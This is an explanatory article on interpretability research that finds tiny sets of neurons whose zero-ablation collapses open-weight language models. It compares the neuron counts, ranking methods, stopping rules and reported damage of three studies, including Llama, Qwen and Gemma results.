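# Small sets of neurons whose removal collapses a language model

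## What is a neuron in a language model, and how is one removed?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all such models use the Transformer architecture, a stack of many near-identical layers, and their behaviour depends on billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models, switch off part of it and see what goes wrong.

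In 2025 and 2026 several groups removed individual neurons, the smallest channels in the network, from language models. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 open-weight models for the smallest group of neurons whose removal would ruin the model. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used a different method to search for the same thing in 19 models. Both teams report that removing a tiny fraction of the neurons makes a model collapse, meaning that it loses all usable output on every task tested. Qin and colleagues call these neurons "critical" and Ji and colleagues call them "keystone" neurons; here, "critical set" means any small set with this effect. The two teams count neurons differently, and the claim that so few neurons matter is hard to judge without knowing what each team counted.

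### One token's path through the model

When Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion weights, processes the prompt "The capital of France is", it first looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. The vector for the last token, "is", starts that token's residual stream, a running total to which every later part of the model adds its output. After the last layer, this total must contain the information needed to give "Paris" a high probability.

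The stack has 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Neither block works on the residual stream directly. A step with the name RMSNorm first divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i \cdot \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

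Here *d* is 4,096, *g* is a set of learned scale factors and ε is a very small constant that prevents division by zero. The division discards the overall size of the vector and keeps the proportions between its entries. If one entry grows enormous, the division shrinks all the others towards zero. These models contain a few such entries, called "massive activations".

The attention block moves information from one token to another using four matrices. Three of them, the query, key and value projections, each multiply the normalised vector to produce a new vector. The query has 4,096 numbers, split into 32 groups of 128 called heads. Keys and values have 8 heads, so 1,024 numbers each, and four query heads share each key head. (The head size of 128 comes from the model settings reprinted in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025).) For the token "is", each head multiplies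 its query with the key of every token so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. One head might put most of its weight on "France". The fourth matrix, the output projection, then mixes the results of all 32 heads into 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It widens the vector, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it again, using a gate projection, an up-projection and a down-projection:

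$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

The gate and the up-projection each turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry of the gate vector scales the matching entry of the up vector. The down-projection (`down_proj` in the code) turns the 14,336 products back into 4,096 numbers, which again go into the residual stream.

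After the last layer, the model applies one more RMSNorm and multiplies the vector at "is" by a final matrix to get a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

### What counts as a neuron

For a long time, "neuron" in a Transformer mostly meant a hidden unit of the feed-forward block, one of the 14,336 entries of *h*. Work that uses this definition, some of it cited by Ji and colleagues, describes feed-forward layers as key-value memories in which neuron activations control the recall of facts. By this definition, Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total.

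Ji and colleagues use the word more broadly. For them every row or column of a projection matrix is a neuron, and they include the four attention projections. A neuron's activation is the single number that its channel produces for a given token, before any nonlinear function comes into play. So one neuron can be an entry of a query vector and another can be an entry of the up vector. Their total for Llama-3.1-8B is 1,245,184, and the model's published dimensions reproduce it exactly:

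| Projection | Numbers in | Numbers out | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 14,336 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| One layer | | | 38,912 |
| All 32 layers | | | 1,245,184 |

The down-projection has only 4,096 outputs, so the sum comes out right only if its row counts inputs instead. Counting the gate in its place would give the same sum, but Ji and colleagues list the up- and down-projections and never mention the gate. If they did count inputs, their definition of activation does not quite fit this matrix, because its inputs are the entries of *h*, which have already been through the nonlinear step.

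Setting an entry of the up vector to zero makes the corresponding product in *h* zero, which has exactly the same effect on everything downstream as setting that entry of *h* to zero directly. Removing the up-neuron or the down-neuron with the same number therefore switches off the same hidden unit. Counted by the effect of removal, the 1,245,184 neurons would amount to 786,432 distinct ones. This makes little difference to a claim about thirty neurons, but it shows that the total depends on how neurons are counted.

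The neuron count is even less certain elsewhere in the same paper. In one control experiment, Ji and colleagues remove increasing numbers of random neurons and give 144,064 as ten percent of the total, which implies about 1.44 million neurons in a model of the same shape. All ten counts in that experiment are consistent with the key and value projections having 4,096 neurons each, which is the number one would get by counting inputs there too.

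Qin and colleagues count far more neurons, over 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-parameter model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has the dimensions in the table above, they report that five neurons make up 2.21 × 10⁻⁸ of the total. That implies roughly 226 million neurons, about 180 times the count of Ji and colleagues. They do not explain how they arrive at their totals, so percentages from the two papers should not be compared. Absolute numbers are easier to compare, provided one also checks which matrix the neurons belong to. An output channel of the down-projection feeds one fixed entry of the residual stream, whereas an input channel is a hidden unit that can contribute to all 4,096 entries.

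### Switching a neuron off

To remove a neuron, also called "ablating" or "masking" it, a researcher runs the model as usual but replaces the neuron's activation with a different number. The model's stored weights don't change, and it isn't retrained. Later neurons compute different values because their inputs have changed, and the resulting damage is part of what the experiment measures.

The awkward question is which number to write in. A Transformer has no null value for the output of one of its parts, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so every ablation has to put something there. Three choices are common:

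- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero at every token.
- Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a collection of texts; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, takes the average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text.
- Resampling ablation replaces the activation with the value that the same neuron takes on some other input.

Zero is the most common replacement value for single neurons, according to *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), and Qin and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both use it for their main results. Nothing in training makes zero a neutral state, even though it looks like "off", which is why *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it "an arbitrary value to the model".

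Suppose a neuron's activation lies between 39 and 41 on every token. Mean ablation would set it to 40, removing only the slight variation around that value. Zero ablation would set it to 0, far outside its normal range. Because all the blocks read from and write to one residual stream, the later layers would then receive inputs unlike any in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason researchers consider zero ablation the more aggressive method, since zeroing a part that is irrelevant to the task can still disrupt parts that are relevant. The concern is fairly strong for keystone neurons, because Ji and colleagues select them for their high activations.

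### Two yardsticks for a broken model

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A perplexity of 10 means that the model does as well as if it were choosing at random among ten equally likely tokens each time. The intact Llama-3.1-8B is close to that, at 9.70 on the web texts of the C4 collection in the measurements of Ji and colleagues.

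If Llama 3 lost all information about language and gave every token the same probability, that probability would be 1/128,256 and the perplexity would be 128,256, the size of the vocabulary. (Meta's report rounds this to 128,000; the remaining tokens are special markers, such as the one for the start of a text.) Perplexity has no upper limit, however. A perplexity of one million means that the true next token receives, on a geometric average, a probability of one in a million, about an eighth of what uniform guessing would give it. The model must be confidently assigning probability to other tokens, because its output layer is receiving a definite but misleading signal.

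Large perplexity values need careful interpretation because a few very bad predictions can account for much of the increase. Perplexity is calculated from the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a text. If a model gives nine tokens out of ten a probability of one in ten, and the last token a probability of one in a trillion, its perplexity on that text is about 126. It would be 10 if the last token also had a probability of one in ten.

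Perplexity can also miss some kinds of damage. Researchers compute it by giving the model the genuine text before each token, however badly the model predicted that text. When a model answers a question, it must continue from its own output, so one bad token becomes part of the context for the next. A damaged model may therefore keep a tolerable perplexity and still be unable to finish a sentence. To interpret any report of collapse, readers need to know whether the researchers measured perplexity, accuracy on tasks, or both.

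Ji and colleagues use MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question. A model that picks at random scores about 25 percent on such a test, which serves as the floor for accuracy. A score of exactly zero would therefore be surprising, since the probability of a random guesser missing 100 questions in a row is about three in ten trillion. Ignorance couldn't explain a zero, because avoiding the right answer every time takes as much information as finding it.

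The likely explanation is that the model gave no readable answer. In the MMLU prompts they print, Ji and colleagues ask the model to end with the line "The final answer is" followed by a letter. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options, Qin and colleagues accept only one exact sentence and allow the model 50 tokens to produce it. Their sample answers are consistent with this explanation. In one, a damaged 70-billion-parameter Llama model printed a row of backslashes instead of "Paris".

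A zero of this sort shows that the model can no longer write a usable answer, but not that the network has lost all trace of the answer. A researcher could instead count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, and even a completely broken model would then score near 25 percent. This chance score is not a useful benchmark on open-ended tasks such as mathematics or programming, where random guessing scores close to zero.

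Ji and colleagues zero 30 of 1,245,184 neurons, or about one in 41,500, in the smallest case they report for Llama-3.1-8B. They leave the rest of the model unchanged.

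## How do researchers find the few neurons a model depends on?

Llama-3.1-8B contains roughly 10¹⁵⁰ different sets of thirty neurons, too many to test. Every team working on the problem instead gives each neuron a score, sorts the neurons by score, and switches off more and more of them from the top of the list until the model breaks. Teams score neurons differently and use different rules for deciding that a model has broken, so their results vary widely. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one search ends with 2,090 neurons and another with three.

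### Four prompts and an intersection

Ji and colleagues start from four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. Their first group consists of an exam question about shared files in an operating system, a request for the distance between two points, a request for a Python function that identifies non-prime numbers, and a word problem in Chinese about two sisters' chocolates. The model writes a full answer to each. At every token of the answer, the researchers record the activation of every neuron, and they then average the absolute values:

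$$\bar{a}_i(p) = \frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p} |a_i(p,t)|$$

Here *i* is the neuron, *p* the prompt and *T*ₚ the number of tokens in the answer. Because the score is an average, a neuron that is steadily active can outrank one that spikes briefly. A neuron that reaches 1,000 on one token and stays near zero on the other 499 averages about 2, so it ranks below a neuron that stays at 3 throughout. The average leaves out the prompt's tokens, so a neuron that is active only at the very start of the prompt scores near zero.

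The researchers then sort the neurons separately within each block, meaning one type of matrix in one layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 192 such blocks, six in each of its 32 layers. Typical activations can differ a lot from one matrix to another, and a single list for the whole model might fill up with neurons from whichever matrices produce the largest numbers. In each block and for each prompt, they keep the top fraction ρ. A neuron becomes a candidate only if it is on the list for all four prompts:

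$$S_{\text{cand}} = \bigcap_{p} \{\, i : i \text{ is in the top } \rho \text{ of its block for prompt } p \,\}$$

In the second stage, they set a growing fraction α of the top-ranked neurons to zero and test the model at each value of α.

Ji and colleagues don't give enough detail for others to repeat this. They give no value for ρ or α, and they don't explain how they combine four separate averages into the single ranking that the second stage needs. Their caption to a plot for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct describes a simpler version with only one threshold, in which they take the top α for each prompt, mask the neurons that appear in all four lists, then raise α and repeat.

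The missing value of ρ matters because four lists can overlap by luck. Suppose that ρ was 5 percent and that the four rankings had nothing to do with one another. A given neuron would then make all four lists with probability 0.05⁴, and the expected number of candidates in Llama-3.1-8B would be

$$0.05^4 \times 1{,}245{,}184 \approx 7.8$$

At 7 percent, the same calculation gives 30 neurons, the size of the set that Ji and colleagues report for this model. At 0.1 percent, it gives about a millionth of a neuron. So without the value of ρ, the size of an intersection is no evidence that the neurons in it have anything in common.

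Their stability test is much better evidence. They repeated the analysis with five groups of four prompts, with no question in more than one group, and compared the resulting sets in pairs. For each pair, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one of them. The average ranged from 73.77 percent for Mixtral-8x7B to 97.41 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the 30-neuron set in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B it was 86.67 percent, so two sets of this size share about 28 neurons. Two random sets of thirty would almost always share none. If the intersections were due to chance, new questions would have given different neurons, so chance is not a serious explanation, whatever ρ was.

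The three lowest overlaps all come from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. A different question may use different experts, which would lower the overlap even if each expert had its own fixed set of important neurons.

The test covers a narrow range of prompts, though. All five groups draw on the same four benchmarks. The instructions around the exam and mathematics questions hardly change from group to group, and the multilingual prompt is always school arithmetic in Chinese. The test therefore shows that changing the question makes little difference. Changing the kind of task might make more, because with ρ held fixed, each added prompt can only remove neurons from an intersection. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that adding more kinds of task might not lead to a unique, fully stable set.

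### Noise in the input

Qin and colleagues don't ask the model to generate anything while they rank its neurons. They take one passage from Wikipedia, which they describe as 30 tokens long, and look up the vector for each token as usual. They then add random Gaussian noise to every entry of those vectors, run the model and record how far each neuron's activation has moved. After 100 such runs, the score of neuron *s* is

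$$\mathrm{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| A_s(x) - A_s(x + \sigma\,\epsilon_k) \right|, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

with *K* = 100 samples and a noise scale σ of 5. *A*ₛ(*x*) is the activation on the clean text.

The entries of a token's vector in a Llama model are usually far smaller than 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 drowns out the text. The score then measures roughly how far a neuron's activation on real text is from its activation on what is essentially noise. Because the score uses the absolute difference, it favors neurons with very large activations. A neuron that drops from 300 to 100 scores 200, while one that flips from 1 to −1 scores 2, even though the second changed more in relative terms. The ranking therefore probably depends more on activation size than the word "sensitivity" suggests.

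The researchers next mask neurons from the top of the list, one more at each step. With the first *n* neurons set to zero, they compute

$$\Delta(x, S_n) = \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{masked}}(x)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{intact}}(x)}$$

and they stop as soon as Δ reaches 1, which means that perplexity has risen tenfold. The algorithm they print takes the same text *x* for the ranking and for this check. So the whole search needs one short passage, 101 runs of the model for the ranking and one more run for every neuron added. That is cheap enough for a 72-billion-parameter model.

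However, the search only tests sets made up of the first *n* neurons on the list. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the most damaging neurons are near the top. If the top neuron were harmless and the next three did all the damage, the method would still return four. They checked for smaller sets in two small Llama models by masking every subset of the four neurons they had found, and only masking all four caused a collapse. This rules out a smaller set within the four, but not a set of three further down the list.

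In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the number of critical neurons found fluctuates when the noise is below σ = 5, then stays at seven up to σ = 8, the largest value tested. It also settles at seven once there are more than 80 noisy samples. Passages of fewer than ten tokens gave anywhere from 10 to 39 neurons, while passages of ten or more tokens gave seven every time. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the researchers tried 16 passages in English, French, German, Chinese and Spanish, including encyclopaedia entries, news items and film descriptions, and found three neurons with each. They state that these were the same three neurons, but list only the number for each passage.

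### What the 1.1 billion neurons are

The formula for the score uses one activation per neuron, but a neuron produces one number per token and the passage has many tokens. Qin and colleagues don't explain whether they averaged over the tokens or treated each neuron at each position as a separate unit. Their neuron counts strongly suggest the second.

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has about 6.9 million output channels in its seven types of projection matrix. The paper's figure of over 1.1 billion neurons is some 160 times as many, and no way of counting rows and columns closes a gap of that size. The critical-neuron counts and shares that Qin and colleagues report give a total for every other model too, just as they gave 226 million for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The next step is to divide each total by the model's number of channels, using the dimensions that the developers publish. One formula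 for the channels works very well:

$$\text{layers} \times (4\,d + 2\,d_{\text{kv}} + 3\,d_{\text{ff}})$$

Here *d* is the width of the residual stream, *d*ₖᵥ the size of the key vector and *d*_ff the width of the feed-forward block.

| Model | Critical neurons | Share (10⁻⁸) | Implied total (millions) | Channels | Total ÷ channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 6.43 | 62.2 | 540,672 | 115.1 |
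| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 2.21 | 226.2 | 1,966,080 | 115.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 10.19 | 107.9 | 939,008 | 115.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 21.12 | 108.9 | 939,008 | 116.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 7.79 | 115.5 | 1,041,408 | 110.9 |

The last column is close to a whole number in every row, and a multiplier of 115 or 116 reproduces the published share for all 17 Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The two Phi-3 models, which merge some of these matrices, don't fit the formula. The third and fourth rows are the most informative pair because the two models have identical dimensions. Any count of channels would give the same total for both, yet the DeepSeek version has one extra unit per channel. DeepSeek's tokenizer puts a start marker before the text and Qwen's doesn't, which would account for exactly one more position. Gemma splits text into tokens differently from both, and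 its multiplier is 111.

So "neuron" in these totals almost certainly means one channel at one token position. This doesn't explain why the multiplier is 115, since a passage of 30 tokens should give about 30. The seven projection matrices also produce only 3*d* + 2*d*ₖᵥ + 2*d*_ff outputs per layer, but the count includes one more vector of width *d* and one more of width *d*_ff. Those might be the final output of the feed-forward block and the result of the SiLU function, but that is a guess.

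The published shares are therefore more than a hundred times too small if a neuron means a channel. Three neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model are then three of about ten million channels on this list, which is still a tiny fraction.

Qin and colleagues identify a masked neuron by its layer and index without mentioning position, which suggests that they set a channel to zero at every token. If the index also covers positions, "three neurons" could mean three channels at one token or one channel at three tokens, which would be different experiments with different explanations. The stability across languages weakly suggests that the index does cover positions, since passages in Chinese and Spanish have hardly anything in common at a fixed position except the marker at the start. However, channels zeroed at every token could be just as stable.

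### Activation times gradient

The third procedure comes from work on models that take images as well as text. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two of them, LLaVA-1.5-7b and InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b. In both, a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, a connecting module translates these, and a language model with about seven billion parameters writes the answer. The researchers showed the models 300 photographs from each of ten categories, such as dogs, sofas and trains, always with the prompt "Describe the object in this image". They recorded activations after the model had generated its first token and scored each neuron with

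$$I_{\ell,j} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left| \frac{\partial L_m}{\partial a_{\ell,j}} \right|^{\gamma} \cdot \left| a_{\ell,j} \right|$$

where ℓ is the layer, *j* the neuron's index within it, *M* the number of images and *L* the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes when the activation changes slightly.

With γ = 1, the score is a rough estimate of the damage from zero ablation, made without ablating anything. If the loss were a linear function of the activation, moving the activation from *a* to zero would change the loss by *a* times the derivative. Researchers who prune networks have long used similar criteria. With γ = 0, the derivative drops out and the score is the average size of the activation.

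Lu and colleagues set γ to 0 for LLaVA and to 1 for InstructBLIP. They say they chose these values empirically, and argue that gradients are essential for InstructBLIP because its connecting module routes image information through several attention steps. They rank neurons across all layers at once, but search one type of matrix at a time. In the language model, they search the gate projection, which has 11,008 outputs per layer, and the down-projection, which has 4,096.

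Removing four down-projection neurons was enough to collapse LLaVA, and they were the same four for every category of image. In InstructBLIP, the number ranged from about 1,000 neurons for cars and tables to about 14,400 for trains, measured in steps of 100. Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust. That may be true, but they also used different scores to rank the two models' neurons, and a poor ranking inflates the count by putting many harmless neurons ahead of the damaging ones. To separate the two explanations, they would have to rank InstructBLIP's neurons by activation alone, and they report no such test.

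### Where the search stops

The rules for declaring a collapse differ at least as much as the scores:

| | Keystone search | Noise search | Vision-language search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input for the ranking | Four prompts | One short passage | 3,000 images, one prompt |
| Tokens measured | All generated tokens | The given passage | After the first generated token |
| Score | Average absolute activation | Average change under noise | Activation, times gradient in one model |
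| Ranked against | Same layer, same matrix type | The whole model | All layers, one matrix type |
| Stops when | No threshold given; final sets score zero on four benchmarks | Perplexity is ten times that of the intact model | Perplexity is ten times that of the previous step, and captions no longer match images |

Lu and colleagues measure the match between caption and image with CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text fits a picture. The two intact models score between about 28 and 33. The search requires a score of 22 or less, because random pairs of images and texts score between 15 and 22. They also use perplexity in an unusual way, describing it as a test of whether the damaged model can still follow the intact model's output. That would explain why it starts near 2, since a model's own captions are easy for it to predict.

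Because the rule compares each step with the previous one, it can only find sudden collapses. If perplexity rose fivefold at each of ten successive steps, it would end up nearly ten million times higher without triggering the rule. The rule also depends on the step size, because adding 100 neurons at once makes a tenfold jump more likely than adding one.

For the noise search, Qin and colleagues tested several thresholds for the rise in perplexity on three models. In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons was enough whether the threshold was 0.8 or 20 orders of magnitude. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it took 45 neurons to raise perplexity tenfold, and masking 1,000 didn't raise it a hundredfold. The researchers chose tenfold because the search then succeeded on all three models. With a hundredfold threshold, the search would have found no critical set in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct within its range, and the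 claim that every tested model has one would have failed.

In five of the 19 models Ji and colleagues studied, zeroing the keystone set reduces accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks but raises perplexity on C4 less than tenfold. These models therefore haven't collapsed by the noise search's tenfold rule. In Qwen3-8B, for example, perplexity rises only from 15.74 to 19.53.

In all three studies, the researchers remove more and more neurons until the model breaks, then give the removed neurons a name, such as "the critical set". Removing that set therefore causes collapse by definition, at least on the data used to decide when to stop. Removing neurons in any order, even a random one, would eventually break the model, so the surprising result is how few neurons have to be removed.

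It also matters whether the collapse extends to data not used in the search. The noise search tests this best, since it finds the neurons using one passage and then measures the damage on two large text collections and, for three models, on seven benchmarks. Ji and colleagues take their detection prompts from the four benchmarks on which they measure the collapse, although they also check it separately on C4 and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lu and colleagues rank neurons on one set of images and evaluate on another, but they use the second set both to decide where to stop and to report the damage. They also acknowledge that their method finds a set large enough to cause a collapse, but not necessarily the smallest.

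### Can activation size find these neurons?

Qin and colleagues compared their noise ranking with two simpler ones in three models of 70 or 72 billion parameters. One ranks neurons by the size of their activations, the other by the size of the gradient of perplexity with respect to each neuron. They masked up to 1,000 neurons in each order. Masking by activation size raised perplexity more than random masking did, while the effect of masking by gradient size levelled off quickly. Neither caused anything close to the collapse they saw after masking three to seven neurons from the noise ranking. They conclude that activation size reflects "computational load rather than functional criticality".

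Gradients fail because they measure the effect of a tiny change, and masking is an enormous one. When Qin and colleagues halved the activations of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, perplexity rose only from 5.54 to 6.09. When they set the activations to zero, it rose to 3.85 million. The loss is nearly flat around the normal operating point and rises sharply further away, so its slope at that point reveals almost nothing about the effect of masking. Qin and colleagues' own explanation, that gradients are tied to specific inputs, is less convincing because their noise score also comes from a single passage. This explanation based on the flat loss strengthens the suspicion about InstructBLIP, whose neurons Lu and colleagues ranked with a gradient term.

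The conclusion about activation is harder to accept, because the other two teams succeeded by scoring neurons on average activation alone. Ji and colleagues used this score, as did Lu and colleagues, who found four neurons in LLaVA with it. Several differences in design could explain the conflicting results.

The results may conflict partly because the teams measured different things. Qin and colleagues judged the rival rankings by perplexity alone, so their plots would have shown little damage to a model like Qwen3-8B, whose perplexity barely rises even though every benchmark score falls to zero. They also stopped at 1,000 neurons, while Ji and colleagues needed 1,077 to collapse Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a Qwen model ten times larger might well need more. Neither difference explains the conflict for the Llama family, where the keystone sets contain between 22 and 126 neurons and perplexity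 rises far more than tenfold.

The scope of the ranking seems a better candidate. The two successful activation searches compare each neuron only with others from the same type of matrix. Qin and colleagues describe no such restriction for their activation ranking, and a single list for the whole model could easily fill up with neurons from matrices that produce large numbers but tolerate damage. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has such matrices. When Qin and colleagues masked the 1,000 attention neurons with the highest noise scores in that model, perplexity rose only from 13.5 to 14.8. The problem gets worse if their list also treats every token position as a separate neuron. One channel with a large activation throughout the passage would then take up 115 places, and the top 1,000 entries could come from as few as nine channels.

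The choice of tokens may matter too. Averaging over generated tokens, as Ji and colleagues do, selects neurons that are steadily active while the model generates text. A ranking over a given passage also includes the opening tokens, where activations can be extremely large for reasons that have little to do with the content. The two approaches could select different sets of neurons that are both indispensable, in which case neither result would refute the other.

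None of this has been tested directly. Neither team tried the other's ranking method, and Qin and colleagues ran their comparison only on models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, larger than any that Ji and colleagues studied. Six smaller models appear in both papers, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which runs on an ordinary laptop. Ranking its neurons both ways, with the same definition of a neuron and the same stopping rule, would settle most of the question.

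## What happens to a model when these neurons are removed?

Ji and colleagues report the broadest failure. They zeroed the keystone neurons in 19 models, most with 0.5 to 30 billion parameters, and ran each model on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), MATH500 (competition mathematics), MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) and EvalPlus (writing code). All 76 scores fell to zero, even though the intact models differed widely in ability. On MMLU, the intact base version of Gemma-3-1B answered 31.6 percent of the questions correctly, not far above chance, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered 86.5 percent. The number of removed neurons ranged from 22 in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

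Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost its entire score on four benchmarks when 90 of its neurons, or 0.0072 percent, were removed. It had scored 71.3 percent on MMLU, 49.6 on MATH500, 79.2 on MGSM and 53.2 on EvalPlus. Its perplexity rose from 11.78 to 522 on the web texts of C4, and from 13.61 to 879 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Perplexity varied far more than accuracy across the 19 models. On C4, it rose about 1,500-fold in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but by only 16 percent in Qwen2.5-0.5B. It also depended on the text, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's perplexity reaching 18,824 on C4 but only 561 on WikiText-2.

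Some of the starting perplexities look odd. The intact instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B has a C4 perplexity of 297 and gets 38.7 percent on MMLU, while the damaged Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct has a lower perplexity, 207, and scores zero. Ji and colleagues give Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a starting perplexity of 11.83 on C4, almost the same as a model eight times its size, while Qin and colleagues measured 21.15. Ji and colleagues' values for the model, 11.83 on C4 and 17.77 on WikiText-2, are also almost identical to those they list for a randomly damaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a copying error seems likely. These problems make the exact size of some perplexity rises doubtful, but they don't affect the zero scores.

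### Three neurons and twenty orders of magnitude

Qin and colleagues collapsed 21 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, by removing between 3 and 45 neurons from each. Removing five or fewer was enough in 12 of the models. Their ICLR 2026 slides give the range as 3 to 10, but six models required removing between 11 and 45. Model size doesn't predict the number. The smallest and largest models both collapsed after losing three neurons, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to lose 45.

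The best-known claim from this work is misleading. In their abstract, Qin and colleagues write that disrupting these neurons can make a 72-billion-parameter model collapse, "with perplexity increasing by up to 20 orders of magnitude". The rise of 20 orders belongs to Gemma-7B, a model about a tenth of that size. The 72-billion-parameter model rose by about 3.3 orders. These are some of the results on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles:

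| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | 20.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.58 | 2.36 × 10¹⁶ | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 | 1.1 |

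The two Gemma models are outliers. Perplexity rises by less than six orders of magnitude in every other model, and the median rise for all 21 is about four. The 3.3-order rise for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is slightly uncertain, because Qin and colleagues give the intact model a perplexity of 10.23 in one experiment and 6.48 in a later one. The lower value fits better with their other large Qwen models and would make the rise about 3.5 orders.

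Once a model can no longer write a word, further increases in perplexity mostly reflect how confidently it predicts the wrong tokens, so Gemma-7B's rise of 20 orders of magnitude doesn't mean that it lost more ability than a model that rose by four. At the other end of the table, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has a perplexity of 101 and still predicts much better than a model guessing uniformly from its vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Nobody knows whether it could still answer questions, because Qin and colleagues ran benchmarks on only three of their 21 models, all with 70 or 72 billion parameters. For the other 18, "collapse" refers to perplexity alone.

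The result for the three large models agrees with that of Ji and colleagues. Accuracy fell to 0.0000 on all seven benchmarks, which cover knowledge, graduate-level science, short factual questions, mathematics, programming, instruction following and school mathematics.

The six smaller models that appear in both studies allow a comparison of the damage on the same text collection:

| Model | Keystone neurons removed | C4 perplexity | Neurons removed after the noise search | C4 perplexity |
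|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 69 | 21.2 → 52.5 | 3 | 22.3 → 1,080,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 42 | 11.8 → 779 | 4 | 21.2 → 1,410,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 563 | 69.2 → 521 | 23 | 49.1 → 1,190 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 12.4 → 18,824 | 10 | 13.0 → 76,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,090 | 27.3 → 7,068 | 3 | 35.6 → 3,700 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 126 | 33.3 → 20,981 | 3 | 23.4 → 255,000 |

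In five of the six models, removing the much smaller set raised perplexity more. This is partly to be expected, because the noise search looks for a rise in perplexity, while Ji and colleagues looked for a loss of accuracy.

### What the damaged models write

Qin and colleagues asked several models five simple questions before and after the removal. For the capital of France, they got these replies:

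| Model | Neurons removed | Intact model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | Paris | A row of backslashes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | The capital of France is Paris | A row of backslashes |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | The capital of France is Paris. | Chinese characters mixed with brackets, quotation marks and slashes |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4 | Paris | ettoettoetto |

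These models don't produce a sentence at all, whereas a model that had only forgotten some geography might write a wrong answer such as "Lyon".

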